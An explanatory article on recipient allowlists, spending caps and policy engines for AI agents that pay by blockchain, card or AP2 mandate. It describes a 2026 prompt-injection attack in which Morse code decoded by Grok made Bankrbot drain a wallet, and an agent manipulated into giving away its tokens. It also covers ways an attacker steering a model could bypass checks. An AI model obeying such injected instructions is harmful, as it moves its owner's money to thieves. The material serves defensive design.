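# Approved-recipient lists for AI agents that make payments

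## Payment recipients and the reason to limit them

An approved-recipient list, or allowlist, limits an AI agent to paying the people and companies its owner has already named. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act for a person or a company. It can search the web, run other programs and, if it is connected to a wallet, bank account or card, spend money. For example, a trader's agent might buy market data by the query, and a company's agent might pay invoices. Usually no person checks a payment before it goes out, so the owner has to decide in advance where the money may go.

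The language model inside an agent cannot move money by itself. It produces text, some of which is a tool call, a structured request such as "send this amount to this address". Surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides a payment into discovery (the agent finds something to pay for), authorisation, execution and accounting. The recipient list is used during authorisation. A policy engine, which is software outside the model that applies fixed rules, compares the recipient in the tool call with the list before any money moves. The result does not depend on how the model chose the recipient, which is the main reason the check is useful.

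### What names the recipient

To make the comparison, the software needs a payee identifier, the string a payment system uses to identify the recipient. On a blockchain, this is an address, which is 42 characters long on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Anyone can generate an address instantly, for free and without giving a name, and a single seller may use thousands. For a bank transfer, the identifier is an account number and a bank code, which in much of the world form a single string, the IBAN. A bank opens an account only after checking the customer's identity. For a card payment, the identifier is a merchant number that the seller's bank or payment processor assigns. The seller's request to charge the card includes this number, so the buyer never types it.

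The systems also differ in how easily a mistaken payment can be reversed. A cardholder can dispute a charge for fraud or non-delivery within a period of months, and the bank can then take the money back from the seller through a chargeback, though the seller can object. A bank transfer is harder to undo. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but once it has reached the other account, its return tends to depend on the recipient's consent or on a fraud-compensation scheme. Nobody can reverse an ordinary blockchain transfer. The recipient may choose to send the tokens back, and the issuers of some tokens can freeze them, but freezing them does not refund the sender. A payment to the wrong recipient is therefore hardest to recover on a blockchain, where new identities are also easiest to create.

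### Permission by default or refusal by default

An owner can write a recipient rule as an allowlist, where the software refuses payments to anyone not on the list, or as a blocklist, where it refuses payments only to those on the list. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. "Never send money to account 183509" is a blocklist with one entry, and a ban on paying merchants outside an approved list is an allowlist. Software can check either rule mechanically, but not another of the paper's examples, a rule against paying people the owner dislikes, because someone has to interpret it.

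The two kinds of list differ in how they treat a recipient nobody has thought about, a case covered by a long-established principle in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) include "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protection mechanisms: a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965, and give two reasons for it. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and refusing access to those objects is the safer default. Second, a mistake in a rule that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to allow it, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

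Both reasons carry over to payments. An owner who leaves a legitimate data seller off an allowlist finds out the same day, because the agent's purchase fails. But if a thief is missing from a blocklist, the owner sees nothing wrong until the money is gone. A blocklist of blockchain addresses also does little against a thief who generates a new address for each victim, because the list can only contain addresses that somebody has already reported.

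In a later reply, Massacci, a computer scientist at the University of Trento, points out that refusing by default is safe only if a refusal leaves the system in a safe state, which the argument assumes. Refusing a purchase usually does, since the buyer keeps the money and goes without the goods. But an agent that cannot pay a hosting company's new account number may lose the server, and one that cannot pay for a piece of research returns a worse answer. In most cases, these harms are smaller and easier to repair than a payment to a thief.

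### Recipient rules and spending caps

An approved-recipient list limits whom an agent can pay, while a spending cap limits how much the owner can lose. Suppose an agent's wallet holds $500. With a list of ten sellers and no cap, the agent can't pay a stranger, but any one of the ten could receive the whole $500 through overcharging, a stolen account or the agent's own error. With a cap of $20 a day and no list, the agent could pay anyone, but the owner can't lose more than $20 a day.

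The cap has to cover total spending as well as each payment. A limit of $5 per payment, with no limit on the total, lets a dishonest seller empty a $500 wallet in a hundred payments. Hua and colleagues' sample payment rule combines an approved list with a per-payment cap, and a separate rule covers cumulative amounts. Owners have good reason to use all three, because each allows a loss that another prevents.

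### A one-cent purchase over x402

An agent can buy from a seller it has never dealt with by using x402, a protocol for web payments that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. The protocol is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". In the x402 specification's worked example, the buyer purchases market data at a price of 0.01 USDC, or one cent. USDC is a stablecoin, a blockchain token meant to hold the value of a currency, in this case the US dollar.

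The agent begins with an ordinary web request for the data. The seller's server returns code 402 and a quote, which states the amount, the token, the blockchain, a time limit of 60 seconds and the address to pay, given in a field named "payTo". The agent's software chooses one of the payment options and signs an authorisation that repeats the address and the amount. The authorisation is valid for a limited time (65 seconds in the example) and includes a random number that prevents a second withdrawal on the same signature. The agent then sends its request again with the signed authorisation attached.

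The seller's server then usually calls a facilitator, a service that handles the blockchain side of the sale. The facilitator checks the signature, the buyer's balance, the amount and the time, and simulates the transfer to see whether it would succeed. If so, the server prepares the data and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain. Once the transfer is confirmed, the server delivers the data and a record of the payment. Coinbase's *x402* documentation breaks the whole exchange into twelve steps. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes it as taking seconds and requiring no account or human involvement.

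The seller supplies both the price and the payment address. The facilitator checks the recipient against the seller's quote and rejects an authorisation if the addresses differ. This protects the seller from a buyer who pays the wrong party, but it doesn't establish that the agent's owner wanted to deal with this seller. The specification leaves the buyer's budget controls to whoever builds the buyer's software. Version 2 of the protocol also allows the "payTo" address to change from one request to the next, which x402's own site recommends for marketplaces, so a seller the agent has paid before may quote a different address.

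The signature fixes the recipient, so neither the seller nor the facilitator can divert the money afterwards. A check against a list has to come before the signature, because once the agent has sent the signed authorisation, the buyer can in practice no longer refuse the payment. The basic flow also has no refund step.

It is hard to tell how much money moves this way because many x402 payments are wash trades, in which one party pays itself to inflate the numbers. The most careful count found is a joint one by Visa and the data company Artemis. Visa's *Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that the count runs to 21 April 2026 and excludes the wash and test activity that the analysts could identify. The Defiant's *Visa's Sheffield Pegs Adjusted x402 Volume at $19M* puts the adjusted total at about $19 million, with roughly 4,000 wallets accounting for about 90% of it. However, Vaughn's *Visa/Artemis*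 (2026) takes from the same data 109.6 million transactions at an average of $0.14, which multiplies to about $15 million rather than $19 million.

Cryptopolitan (2026) reports a newer figure of 8.7 million transfers for the week of 17 August 2026, worth $367,950 in all, or about four cents each. It does not say whether it removed wash trades, so the true figure may be lower. On any of these counts, the payments are small and very numerous, and no owner will approve them one at a time. A single bad purchase at that price hardly matters, but the rest of the wallet's balance is at risk, because a seller can write any price into a quote and software without a rule of its own may sign it.

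### Two transfers that went wrong

Two incidents from 2026 show what can happen when a stranger supplies the recipient's address and no list restricts who can be paid. Both took place on social media rather than over x402 and involved far more than a few cents.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's words as one stream of text, with no reliable marker to tell them apart. A web page, an email or a reply on social media can therefore contain a sentence that works as a command.

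In May 2026 an attacker used this weakness against Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a bot that transfers tokens on instructions posted there. Grok had a wallet that Bankrbot operated. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, which tagged Bankrbot and told it to send 3 billion DRB tokens to a particular address. Grok had only translated the message, but Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's holder, so the attack required no stolen key. On 4 May Bankrbot reported sending the tokens on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

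OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) estimates the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. Giskard (2026), a company that sells AI security testing, estimates it at $150,000 to $174,000 and adds that the recipient sold the tokens at once.

An allowlist would have stopped this transfer, provided outsiders had no way to switch it off. The attacker's address would not have been on a list drawn up beforehand, and the Morse code disguise would not have affected a check of the address against that list. Bankrbot had transfer limits, but Grok's wallet had come to hold an NFT, a unique blockchain token, that worked as a permission in Bankrbot's system. According to Giskard, this token let Grok bypass the limits. If it had also suspended the allowlist, the list would not have stopped the transfer.

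In the other case, about ten weeks earlier, a user of X openly asked an agent for money. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the trading agent, named Lobstar Wilde, and given it a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. He also gave it an account on X and encouraged it to develop a personality, SolanaFloor reports. "Told him make no mistakes," Pash wrote in a post quoted by HODLFM (2026). Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and directed its fees to the agent's wallet, according to ForkLog. The wallet came to hold about 5% of the token's supply. The user told the agent that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, roughly $310, for treatment, and he included his wallet address. The agent sent him all its LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens.

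Estimates of the loss vary. The agent's own post put it at a quarter of a million dollars, OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) at $441,000, and Noelle's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For* (2026) at about $450,000 on paper. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) estimates that the tokens actually fetched around $40,000 because the market for them was so thin. There are two explanations for the error, and both may be true. BlockEden.xyz describes a confusion between 52,439 tokens, the equivalent of 4 SOL, and 52.4 million. The summary of Pash's own post-mortem blamed a crash after which the agent had lost the state of its conversation.

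A recipient list would also have stopped this transfer, since Pash could not have approved the stranger in advance. But it would have stopped the $310 gift too, and an owner who wants an agent to tip people it meets online cannot use a closed list. A cap suits such an agent better. A limit of $500 per payment would have allowed the gift and blocked this transfer, provided the cap counted the dollar value of every token in the wallet. A cap on SOL alone would not have covered the LOBSTAR, which Pash had never put in the wallet. The mistake was in the amount, so a recipient list would not have stopped it if the agent had been paying an approved seller.

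## How a wallet checks a recipient against the list

Suppose a company's agent needs a credit report, and a seller on the owner's list offers one for 5 USDC. That is expensive for this market, where a request typically costs $0.001 to $5, according to *pay-via-agent-wallet*, Circle's set of instructions for agents. Circle issues USDC and provides wallets for agents.

The model writes a tool call that specifies the blockchain (Base), the token (USDC), the amount (5) and the seller's address. The payment tool turns this into an unsigned transaction and passes it to the wallet provider, the company that runs the wallet. The provider's policy engine checks the transaction and either rejects it or releases it for signing with the wallet's private key, the secret number used to prove that a payment comes from that wallet. The engine has to act before the transaction is signed, because a signed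 transaction is valid no matter who submits it. The provider then sends the signed transaction to the Base network, where the USDC smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that keeps the token's balances, settles the payment by moving 5 USDC from the wallet's balance to the seller's.

### The steps of the check

The check itself is short:

```
check(request):
    payment = decode(request)     # chain, token, recipient, amount
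    if decoding fails:                                  refuse
    if there is no list for payment.chain:              refuse
    if payment.recipient is not in list[payment.chain]: refuse
    if payment.amount > cap_per_payment:                refuse

    lock total[payment.token]
        if total + payment.amount > cap_per_day:        refuse
        total = total + payment.amount
    unlock

    sign exactly this payment
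```

Suppose the caps are 10 USDC per payment and 20 USDC per day, and the agent has already spent 12 USDC today. The credit report costs 5 USDC and brings the total to 17, so the engine allows it. A second report would bring the total to 22, so the engine refuses it. Without the lock, the engine could compare two simultaneous requests with the old total of 12 and allow both. Payments still in progress have to count toward the daily total for the same reason. Solana's *Wallet policies* documents a hosted payment service on the Solana blockchain that counts pending, processing and completed transfers.

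Services define "per day" differently. Solana's service resets the total at midnight UTC, so a wallet with a daily cap of 1,000 USDC could send 1,000 just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. According to its *Command reference*, Circle uses rolling windows, which prevent this. Solana's service also applies the same number to each token separately, so a cap of 1,000 permits both 1,000 USDC and 1,000 SOL on the same day. At the price in the Lobstar Wilde case (about $310 for 4 SOL), the SOL alone would be worth more than $77,000.

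The engine also has to compare amounts in the same unit. USDC has six decimal places, so 5 USDC appears in the transaction as 5,000,000. If the owner enters a cap of 10,000,000, meaning 10 USDC, and the software reads it as whole dollars, it will allow payments of up to 10 million USDC.

A wallet that refuses a payment when decoding fails is following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) applies the same principle in a program that inspects x402 payments before the agent signs them. If the program's privacy filter crashes, the program blocks the payment, since Stantchev reasons that wrongly blocking a payment only delays it.

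### Finding the true recipient

Most of the difficulty is in decoding the transaction to find the recipient. In a token payment on Ethereum or a compatible blockchain, the transaction's "to" field contains the address of the token's contract, not the seller's. The payment details are in the call data, the part of a transaction that tells a contract what to do. For the credit report, the call data consists of a code for the contract's "transfer" function, the seller's address and the number 5,000,000.

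In a USDC payment, the "to" field contains the USDC contract's address, whoever the recipient is. An engine that compared this field with a list of sellers would therefore refuse every USDC payment. If somebody then added the USDC contract to the list to get the agent working again, the engine would allow USDC payments to anyone. A developer who tested the check only on payments in ETH, Ethereum's own currency, would not notice the fault, because in those the "to" field does contain the recipient's address.

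A wallet must check the recipient of an x402 payment differently, because it signs a message and another party submits the transfer. x402's *Scheme*, the specification for fixed-price payments on Ethereum-compatible blockchains, allows three forms of authorisation. A token such as USDC can accept a signed transfer directly. For tokens without that feature, the payment goes through Permit2, a shared contract that withdraws tokens when given a signature. A smart-contract wallet can instead issue a delegation, which lets another party make certain transfers from it.

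| Payment | Address that could mislead the check | Where the recipient is |
|---|---|---|
| ETH transfer | None | The transaction's "to" field |
| USDC transfer | The USDC contract, in the "to" field | The call data |
| x402, signed token transfer | The seller's quoted "payTo" address, which the payload repeats | The "to" field of the signed authorisation |
| x402 through Permit2 | The "spender", which is the same x402 contract for every seller | The "to" field in the signed "witness" data |
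| x402 through a delegation | The contract that manages delegations | The delegation's own conditions, if they restrict recipients |

For a signed token transfer, the wallet needs to check the recipient address in the signature as well as the quoted "payTo" address. The facilitator rejects a payment in which the two differ, but a thief can bypass the facilitator. *ERC-3009* (Kim, Britz and Knott, 2020) lets someone other than the payer submit a signed transfer, so a thief who obtains a signature that names his own address can submit it directly to the token contract.

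According to Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference*, each payload contains exactly one of the three forms, so the engine can tell which field to read. It should refuse any form it cannot decode. Under x402's *Exact Scheme* specification for Solana, the money goes to a token account whose address software calculates from the seller's main address and the token. If the list contains the seller's main address, the engine has to do the same calculation and compare the result with the payment's destination.

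Some wallet software gives its rules only part of the signed message. In *feat*, ggonzalez94 (2026) changed the Open Wallet Standard, a common format for wallets on a user's own computer, to let agents sign structured messages under a policy. The policy receives fields that include the contract, the blockchain and the type of message. A rule that used only those fields could restrict an agent to signing USDC transfers on Base, but not to paying particular sellers.

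### Where to put the check

An owner can put the check in the model's instructions, in the agent's own code, at the wallet provider or in a smart contract. The choice matters most when an attacker controls the model's output, for example through prompt injection. Wherever the check is, the attacker can make the agent waste money on approved sellers up to the spending cap, but the location affects what else the attacker can do.

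The check can be written into the model's instructions. In a published instruction file, Conto, a company that sells payment-policy software, tells the model it "MUST check" Conto's policy engine before sending money. The engine is separate software, but the model has to call it. An attacker who controls the model's output can skip that call and go directly to the wallet. If the wallet has no limits of its own, the attacker can take the whole balance. The instruction may still prevent honest mistakes.

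The check can run in the agent's own code, where the payment tool applies it each time the model asks to pay. Base's developer guide recommends checking the network, the token, the price and the session total before any signature, and keeping these rules independent of what the seller's server returns. Stantchev's program applies limits per payment, per 24 hours and per website. Neither names a recipient list among its checks, although a developer could add one at the same point. Fireblocks, which provides wallets to companies, has an optional list of permitted websites in its x402 software. That list restricts which sites the agent can buy from, but not the payment address, so an attacker who broke into an approved site could quote a new address and still pass the check.

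A check in the agent's code works if the payment tool is the model's only way to access the money. If the agent can also run commands and edit files, as many can, an attacker who controls the model's output may be able to change the list or copy the private key. Stantchev does not cover insider threats to the signing key. A simpler attack is to start a second copy of the program with its own running total of spending, so Base advises developers to save one total that all copies share.

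A wallet provider can keep both the rules and the key away from the agent. Circle's *Agent wallets* describes a key split into two shares, both needed for signing, that the agent never sees. Fireblocks checks each signing request on its own servers, so its rules still apply if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent. The attacker can still request any payment the rules allow and use any wallet function the rules don't cover. Fireblocks therefore recommends giving the agent an account that cannot edit the policy, in a separate vault with a small balance. It also recommends a cap of about 1 USDC per payment, with a person approving anything above a threshold. The 5 USDC credit report would exceed that cap, so it would need a higher one and perhaps a person's approval.

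If the wallet is a smart contract that contains the list, the blockchain rejects any transfer to an unlisted address. Even an attacker with the agent's key, or a dishonest employee of the provider, cannot send funds to an unlisted address unless they can also change the contract or its list. However, each change to the list is a blockchain transaction with a fee, anyone can usually read the list, and a bug in the contract may be hard to fix.

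Signed transfers are a particular risk for contract wallets. *ERC-7598* (Zhang and Chan, 2024) warns that the security of these transfers depends on the wallet's function for validating signatures. That function receives a hash of the message instead of its readable text, so a wallet that applies its list only to outgoing transactions could validate a signed payment to a recipient who isn't on the list.

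For a wallet with a small balance, the provider's check is usually the best choice because it still works when the agent is compromised and the owner doesn't have to write a contract. A larger balance justifies adding a contract check, which makes the owner less dependent on the provider. Checks in the agent's code are still useful in addition, because only they can take into account which website the agent was dealing with.

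### Circle's agent wallets

Circle launched its agent wallets in May 2026 as part of a set of tools for agents (Circle, 2026). The agent operates the wallet through a command-line program, and Circle rejects requests that break the owner's rules.

According to Circle, a wallet with no custom transfer limit is capped at 100 USDC per month, so without a list, the agent could pay 5 USDC to each of twenty strangers in a month. The owner can replace this default with caps per payment, day, week and month, either for one blockchain or for all supported Ethereum-compatible ones. If the owner sets both, the stricter cap applies. The caps count only USDC and EURC, Circle's euro stablecoin, although the wallet can hold other tokens.

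Address rules come in two types. A recipient rule looks at who receives a transfer, and a contract rule looks at which contract the agent calls. The owner can write either as an allowlist or as a blocklist. Each list covers one blockchain, so a seller who accepts payment on both Base and Arc, Circle's own blockchain, needs an entry on each. This is inconvenient but sensible, because the same address on two blockchains doesn't always belong to the same party, particularly if it is a contract. A command to approve two sellers on Base would look like this, with placeholders for the addresses:

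```
circle wallet limit set --address 0xYourWallet --chain BASE \
  --policy-type stablecoin --rule-type recipient-allowlist \
  --targets "[0xSellerA,0xSellerB]"
```

Circle recommends a transfer limit for all blockchains together with a contract allowlist on each blockchain the agent uses. With only these two rules, the agent could still send USDC to any address, up to the limit, because a plain USDC transfer doesn't need the USDC contract to be on the contract allowlist. An owner who wants the agent to pay only approved sellers has to add a recipient allowlist.

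It is less clear how recipient rules apply to x402. Circle's overview says spending limits cover x402 payments, but its description of recipient rules mentions only transfers and token approvals, not signed authorisations. The command-line program has a separate command for signing structured messages, the format x402 uses. An owner can test this by trying to buy something for a cent from an unlisted x402 seller, then having the agent sign an equivalent authorisation directly. The test has to use real money because the policies do not work on test networks.

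Circle emails a one-time code to confirm each rule change. Under *agent-wallet-policy*, Circle's current instructions for agents, a person runs the command in their own terminal. The owner cannot add an address to an existing list because the "set" command fails if the rule already exists. Instead, the owner has to reset the rules for that blockchain, confirm with a code, and enter the complete list again with another code. Between the two steps, that blockchain has no recipient list, and the agent could pay anyone within whatever cap remains. Circle tells owners to record the rules first and verify the restored ones before the agent resumes spending, which in practice means pausing the agent during the edit.

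The same program can also import a wallet from a private key stored on the user's computer. Circle warns that its spending policies do not apply to such a wallet, so money moved there loses every protection described above.

### Cobo, Solana and Chainlink

Cobo, which also provides wallets for agents, uses separate lists for recipients and contracts, and each entry likewise applies to only one blockchain. Its contract rule can be more specific than Circle's because the owner can approve individual functions. For example, the owner can let an agent swap tokens at an exchange contract but not use that contract's administrative functions. The owner submits the lists as part of a "pact", which sets out what the agent may do, and the lists cannot change once the pact is active. This removes the gap that Circle's reset creates, but it suits a payroll agent with known recipients better than one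 that needs to pay new sellers every week.

Solana's service accepts up to 500 addresses per wallet, which is enough for most companies' regular suppliers but not for a marketplace with thousands of sellers. Each entry is a single address, with no patterns or ranges. An earlier version of Solana's *Wallet policies* described only a recipient list and transfer caps. The current version also describes sending a payment to a person for approval and recording each decision along with the version of the rules used to make it.

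Chainlink, which provides software and data for blockchain applications, puts the check in a contract called *AllowPolicy*. A separate component called an extractor takes addresses from the transaction, and the policy cancels the transaction if any of them is not on the list. The developer chooses which addresses the extractor supplies. If it supplies both the sender and the receiver, both need to be on the list, but if it supplies only the sender, the policy doesn't check the receiver. The policy protects only functions that a developer has connected to it. It would not restrict USDC transfers from an ordinary wallet, because the USDC contract does not call it.

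The products differ most in what happens before the owner has filled in a list:

| | Where the check runs | With no entries | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Provider | Any recipient, up to the cap | Reset, then enter it again |
| Cobo | Provider | Any recipient, subject to other rules | Fixed while the pact is active |
| Solana | Provider | Any recipient, subject to other rules | Replace the whole policy |
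| Chainlink | Smart contract | Refuses every transaction | Add or remove one address at a time |

Only Chainlink's policy refuses payments by default. With Solana's service, an empty list means no restriction, so a program that removed the last seller from a list would let the wallet pay anyone. An owner who wants to stop all payments there needs another control, or a list containing only one of their own addresses.

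### Token approvals

A check on each outgoing payment leaves a large gap if it doesn't cover token approvals, which give another address, the spender, permission to withdraw tokens from the wallet later. Exchanges and other blockchain services rely on approvals because a contract cannot otherwise collect tokens from a customer.

Suppose the agent wants to exchange 5 USDC for another token and approves the exchange's contract to withdraw up to 500. The exchange takes 5 and completes the trade. Months later, an attacker finds a flaw in the exchange's contract and uses it to withdraw the other 495. The token contract allows the withdrawal because the approval is still in effect, and the spender can choose any address to receive the money. The wallet doesn't sign this withdrawal, so the policy engine has no transaction to check.

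Many applications request unlimited approvals to avoid asking again. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-3009*, the signed-transfer standard, calls this "infinite" allowance a bad pattern that the wide use of upgradeable contracts has made more dangerous. The owner of an upgradeable contract can replace its code, so a spender that was safe when approved may not be safe later.

Circle's contract rule checks which contract the agent calls but not the spender named in the approval, so if the USDC contract is on the list, the agent can approve any spender. Circle's recipient rule checks the spender for USDC and EURC. However, another copy of Circle's documentation describes the rule as covering only USDC transfers, so an owner who relies on the spender check should test it first. Approvals also count at their full amount against the transfer limits, so the approval for 500 USDC would fail under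 a cap of 20, and an unlimited one would fail under any cap.

These rules apply only to new approvals made through Circle. A spender with an existing allowance can still use it, even after the owner removes that spender from the list. The owner has to cancel the allowance separately, normally by approving the same spender for an amount of zero. It is safer to do this before editing the list, because a recipient rule that no longer includes the spender could also block the cancellation.

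A wallet has to approve the Permit2 contract before using it over x402, and for some tokens it can do so by signing a message that the facilitator submits. An engine that examined only blockchain transactions would miss this approval. x402 also has an "upto" option, which lets the wallet authorise a maximum and the facilitator decide the actual charge at settlement. Fireblocks recommends the exact-amount version unless the price varies. For "upto" payments, the engine should add the maximum to the running total, because the owner could lose that much.

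### Approved contracts that forward money

An address list limits direct transfers to the people and companies on it, but an approved contract can pass money on to others. Cobo's claim that an agent restricted to certain addresses cannot send funds anywhere else, even if an attacker compromises it, is therefore not always true when the list includes contracts. Many exchange contracts let the caller name an address to receive the purchased tokens. An attacker who controls the agent could use an approved exchange to swap 5 USDC and send the result to a thief. Cobo's function rule would not prevent this if it allowed the swap function, because it restricts which function the agent calls and not the recipient named in the call. A bridge, which moves tokens between blockchains, creates a similar problem because the recipient may be on a blockchain that the list doesn't cover.

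Fireblocks' example destination rule for x402 permits USDC payments to specific facilitators' settlement contracts. A settlement contract can serve many sellers, so approving the contract may approve all of them. The contract cannot redirect a signed payment, but this doesn't protect an owner whose agent signed a payment to the wrong seller.

Circle's system for very small payments has the same limitation. The agent first deposits at least 0.5 USDC in a shared contract called GatewayWallet. For each purchase, it signs an authorisation, and Circle validates the signature and adjusts the agent's balance in an internal ledger. In Circle's *EIP-3009 signing* guide, the agent signs against the GatewayWallet contract whoever the seller is, so the contract address does not identify the seller. A check on the deposit confirms only that the money went to GatewayWallet. To restrict which sellers the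 agent can pay, the engine has to read the recipient inside each signed message.

A direct deposit also requires the owner to put the USDC contract on the contract allowlist, and listing it permits approvals to any spender. A recipient allowlist that includes GatewayWallet can block approvals to unlisted spenders. Circle's faster deposit method doesn't need the approval but uses a new address for each deposit, so a fixed recipient list would probably block it.

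If an owner needs a forwarding contract, the engine needs a decoder for that contract so it can find the final recipient in the call data or signed message and check it against the list. If there is no decoder, the owner can still limit the amount the contract can access. For example, an agent that deposits 5 USDC in a payment contract and keeps the other 495 in the wallet can lose only the 5 through that contract, provided it has no other approval and cannot top up the deposit without a check.

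## How cards and signed mandates name the permitted sellers

When an agent pays by card, the seller starts the charge, so the issuer (the bank or company that provided the card) checks the recipient. The seller's payment processor sends the issuer an authorisation request over a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The request contains the amount, the seller's merchant number, name and location, and a four-digit code for its line of business. The issuer compares these details with the card's rules and approves or declines the charge. An attacker who controls the agent can't alter the request, because it never passes through the agent. But the issuer relies on details reported by the seller and its processor, and some of these identify a seller much more precisely than others.

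### Category rules and merchant-locked cards

A category rule permits or forbids charges by line of business. Camera shops have the code 5946, for example, so a card restricted to that code works at any camera shop that accepts the card, but not at an electronics shop (code 5732) that sells the same camera. The seller's bank or processor chooses the code according to the seller's main business, so a department store's camera counter normally has the department store's code. A category rule can stop an agent that buys software from paying casinos and money-transfer services, but it can't distinguish an honest shop from a fraudulent one with the same code.

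A merchant-locked card is a virtual card (a card number without the plastic) that only one merchant can charge. Some issuers let the owner choose the merchant in advance. Others lock the card to whichever merchant charges it first. This stops a thief from using a stolen number at other merchants, but it doesn't restrict which seller the agent pays first, so the card can lock to a fraudulent one. An owner with ten suppliers needs ten cards, which is more work than keeping a single list but allows a separate spending cap for each supplier.

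The lock's reliability depends on which seller detail the issuer matches. A merchant number is specific, but a chain may have a different number for each shop, and a seller that moves to another processor gets a new one. An issuer that matches only the number would then decline a legitimate charge. Matching the name avoids this problem but could let through another business with the same name.

### Payment tokens for one seller

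An agent can also give the seller a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only under certain conditions. It is unrelated to blockchain tokens such as USDC. The payment company Stripe offers a version called the Shared Payment Token, which Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* lists as a private preview. The customer's card details stay in the agent's Stripe account. At checkout, the agent creates a token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time, and sends it to that seller. The seller then charges the token without seeing the card number. The agent can revoke the token at any time.

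Stripe identifies the seller by a Business Network ID, which is more precise than a category or a name. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has one seller profile, a $10 limit and an expiry 24 hours after creation. A thief who copied this token could not charge it through their own business.

However, the agent's side chooses the seller when it creates the token. An attacker who controls the agent could request a token for his own Stripe profile, and Stripe would have no reason to refuse it. To enforce an approved list, the owner's code has to check the seller's ID against the list before creating the token, and keep the Stripe key away from the model.

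Meow, a provider of business accounts, issues Stripe tokens through its own service. The sample request contains an amount, an expiry in minutes and the merchant's name as ordinary text, but no Business Network ID. How well such a token restricts the seller depends on how Meow matches the name to a business.

Mastercard's system for agents, Verifiable Intent, is a signed record that connects the cardholder's instructions to the agent's purchase. Mastercard presents it mainly as an audit trail for disputes. According to the project's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, software also verifies the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. If a cardholder approved a $50 red camera from one shop, the agent could therefore buy a blue one there without the software automatically refusing the purchase.

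Visa Intelligent Commerce also replaces the card number with a token and lets the cardholder set conditions. This kind of token mainly ties the card to a particular agent. Any limit on sellers has to come from the cardholder's instructions, and its precision depends on how those instructions identify a seller.

Instructions can also go out of date. EMVCo, the standards body owned by the card networks, has proposed a shared service that would record the status of each permission, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. Before approving a charge, a bank could then check whether the cardholder had withdrawn permission.

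### An AP2 purchase while the user is away

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lists the permitted sellers in a signed record called a mandate. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, version 0.2 followed in April 2026, and work on the standard is continuing at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards.

If the user is present, no list is necessary, because the user sees and approves the final purchase, including the seller. This may suit most shoppers for now, since Mastercard reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase on its own. If the user is away, they sign an "open" mandate in advance that sets conditions for the purchase. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one specific purchase, which should meet those conditions.

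Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, and the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. One of these companies is the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds the user's card or account details and releases them for a payment.

Suppose a user wants a particular camera for no more than $50 and trusts two shops, Shop A and Shop B. In simplified form, the conditions in the open payment mandate would be:

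```
"constraints": [
  { "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD", "max": 5000 },
  { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
    "allowed": [ { "id": "shop_a", "name": "Shop A" },
                 { "id": "shop_b", "name": "Shop B" } ] },
  { "type": "payment.reference",
    "conditional_transaction_id": "<hash of open checkout mandate>" }
]
```

The open checkout mandate contains a similar list of allowed merchants and the identifier of the camera. The purchase then goes through these steps, which follow AP2's *Flow Examples*:

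1. The agent drafts both open mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved.
2. The trusted surface shows the conditions to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint, for example. It then signs the mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the camera at Shop B for $46, and Shop B returns a signed checkout with the item and the price.
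4. The agent fills in the closed mandates, with Shop B as the payee and 4,600 cents as the amount, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of Shop B's checkout, a short fingerprint of the data that would change if anyone altered the order.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the signatures and compares the payee and amount with the user's conditions. If they match, it issues a payment token.
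6. The agent sends the token and both checkout mandates to Shop B, which checks that the order is unchanged and that the shop and camera are permitted.
7. Shop B's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Other offers would have produced different results:

| Offer the agent accepts | Result |
|---|---|
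| The camera from Shop A for $52 | The credential provider refuses: the amount exceeds 5,000 cents |
| The camera from Shop C for $40 | The credential provider refuses: Shop C is not an allowed payee |
| A different camera from Shop B for $45 | Shop B should refuse: the item does not match |

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary code, even if a company uses a language model elsewhere in the process, so a persuasive message from the agent can't get the credential provider to accept Shop C.

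### What the mandate leaves open

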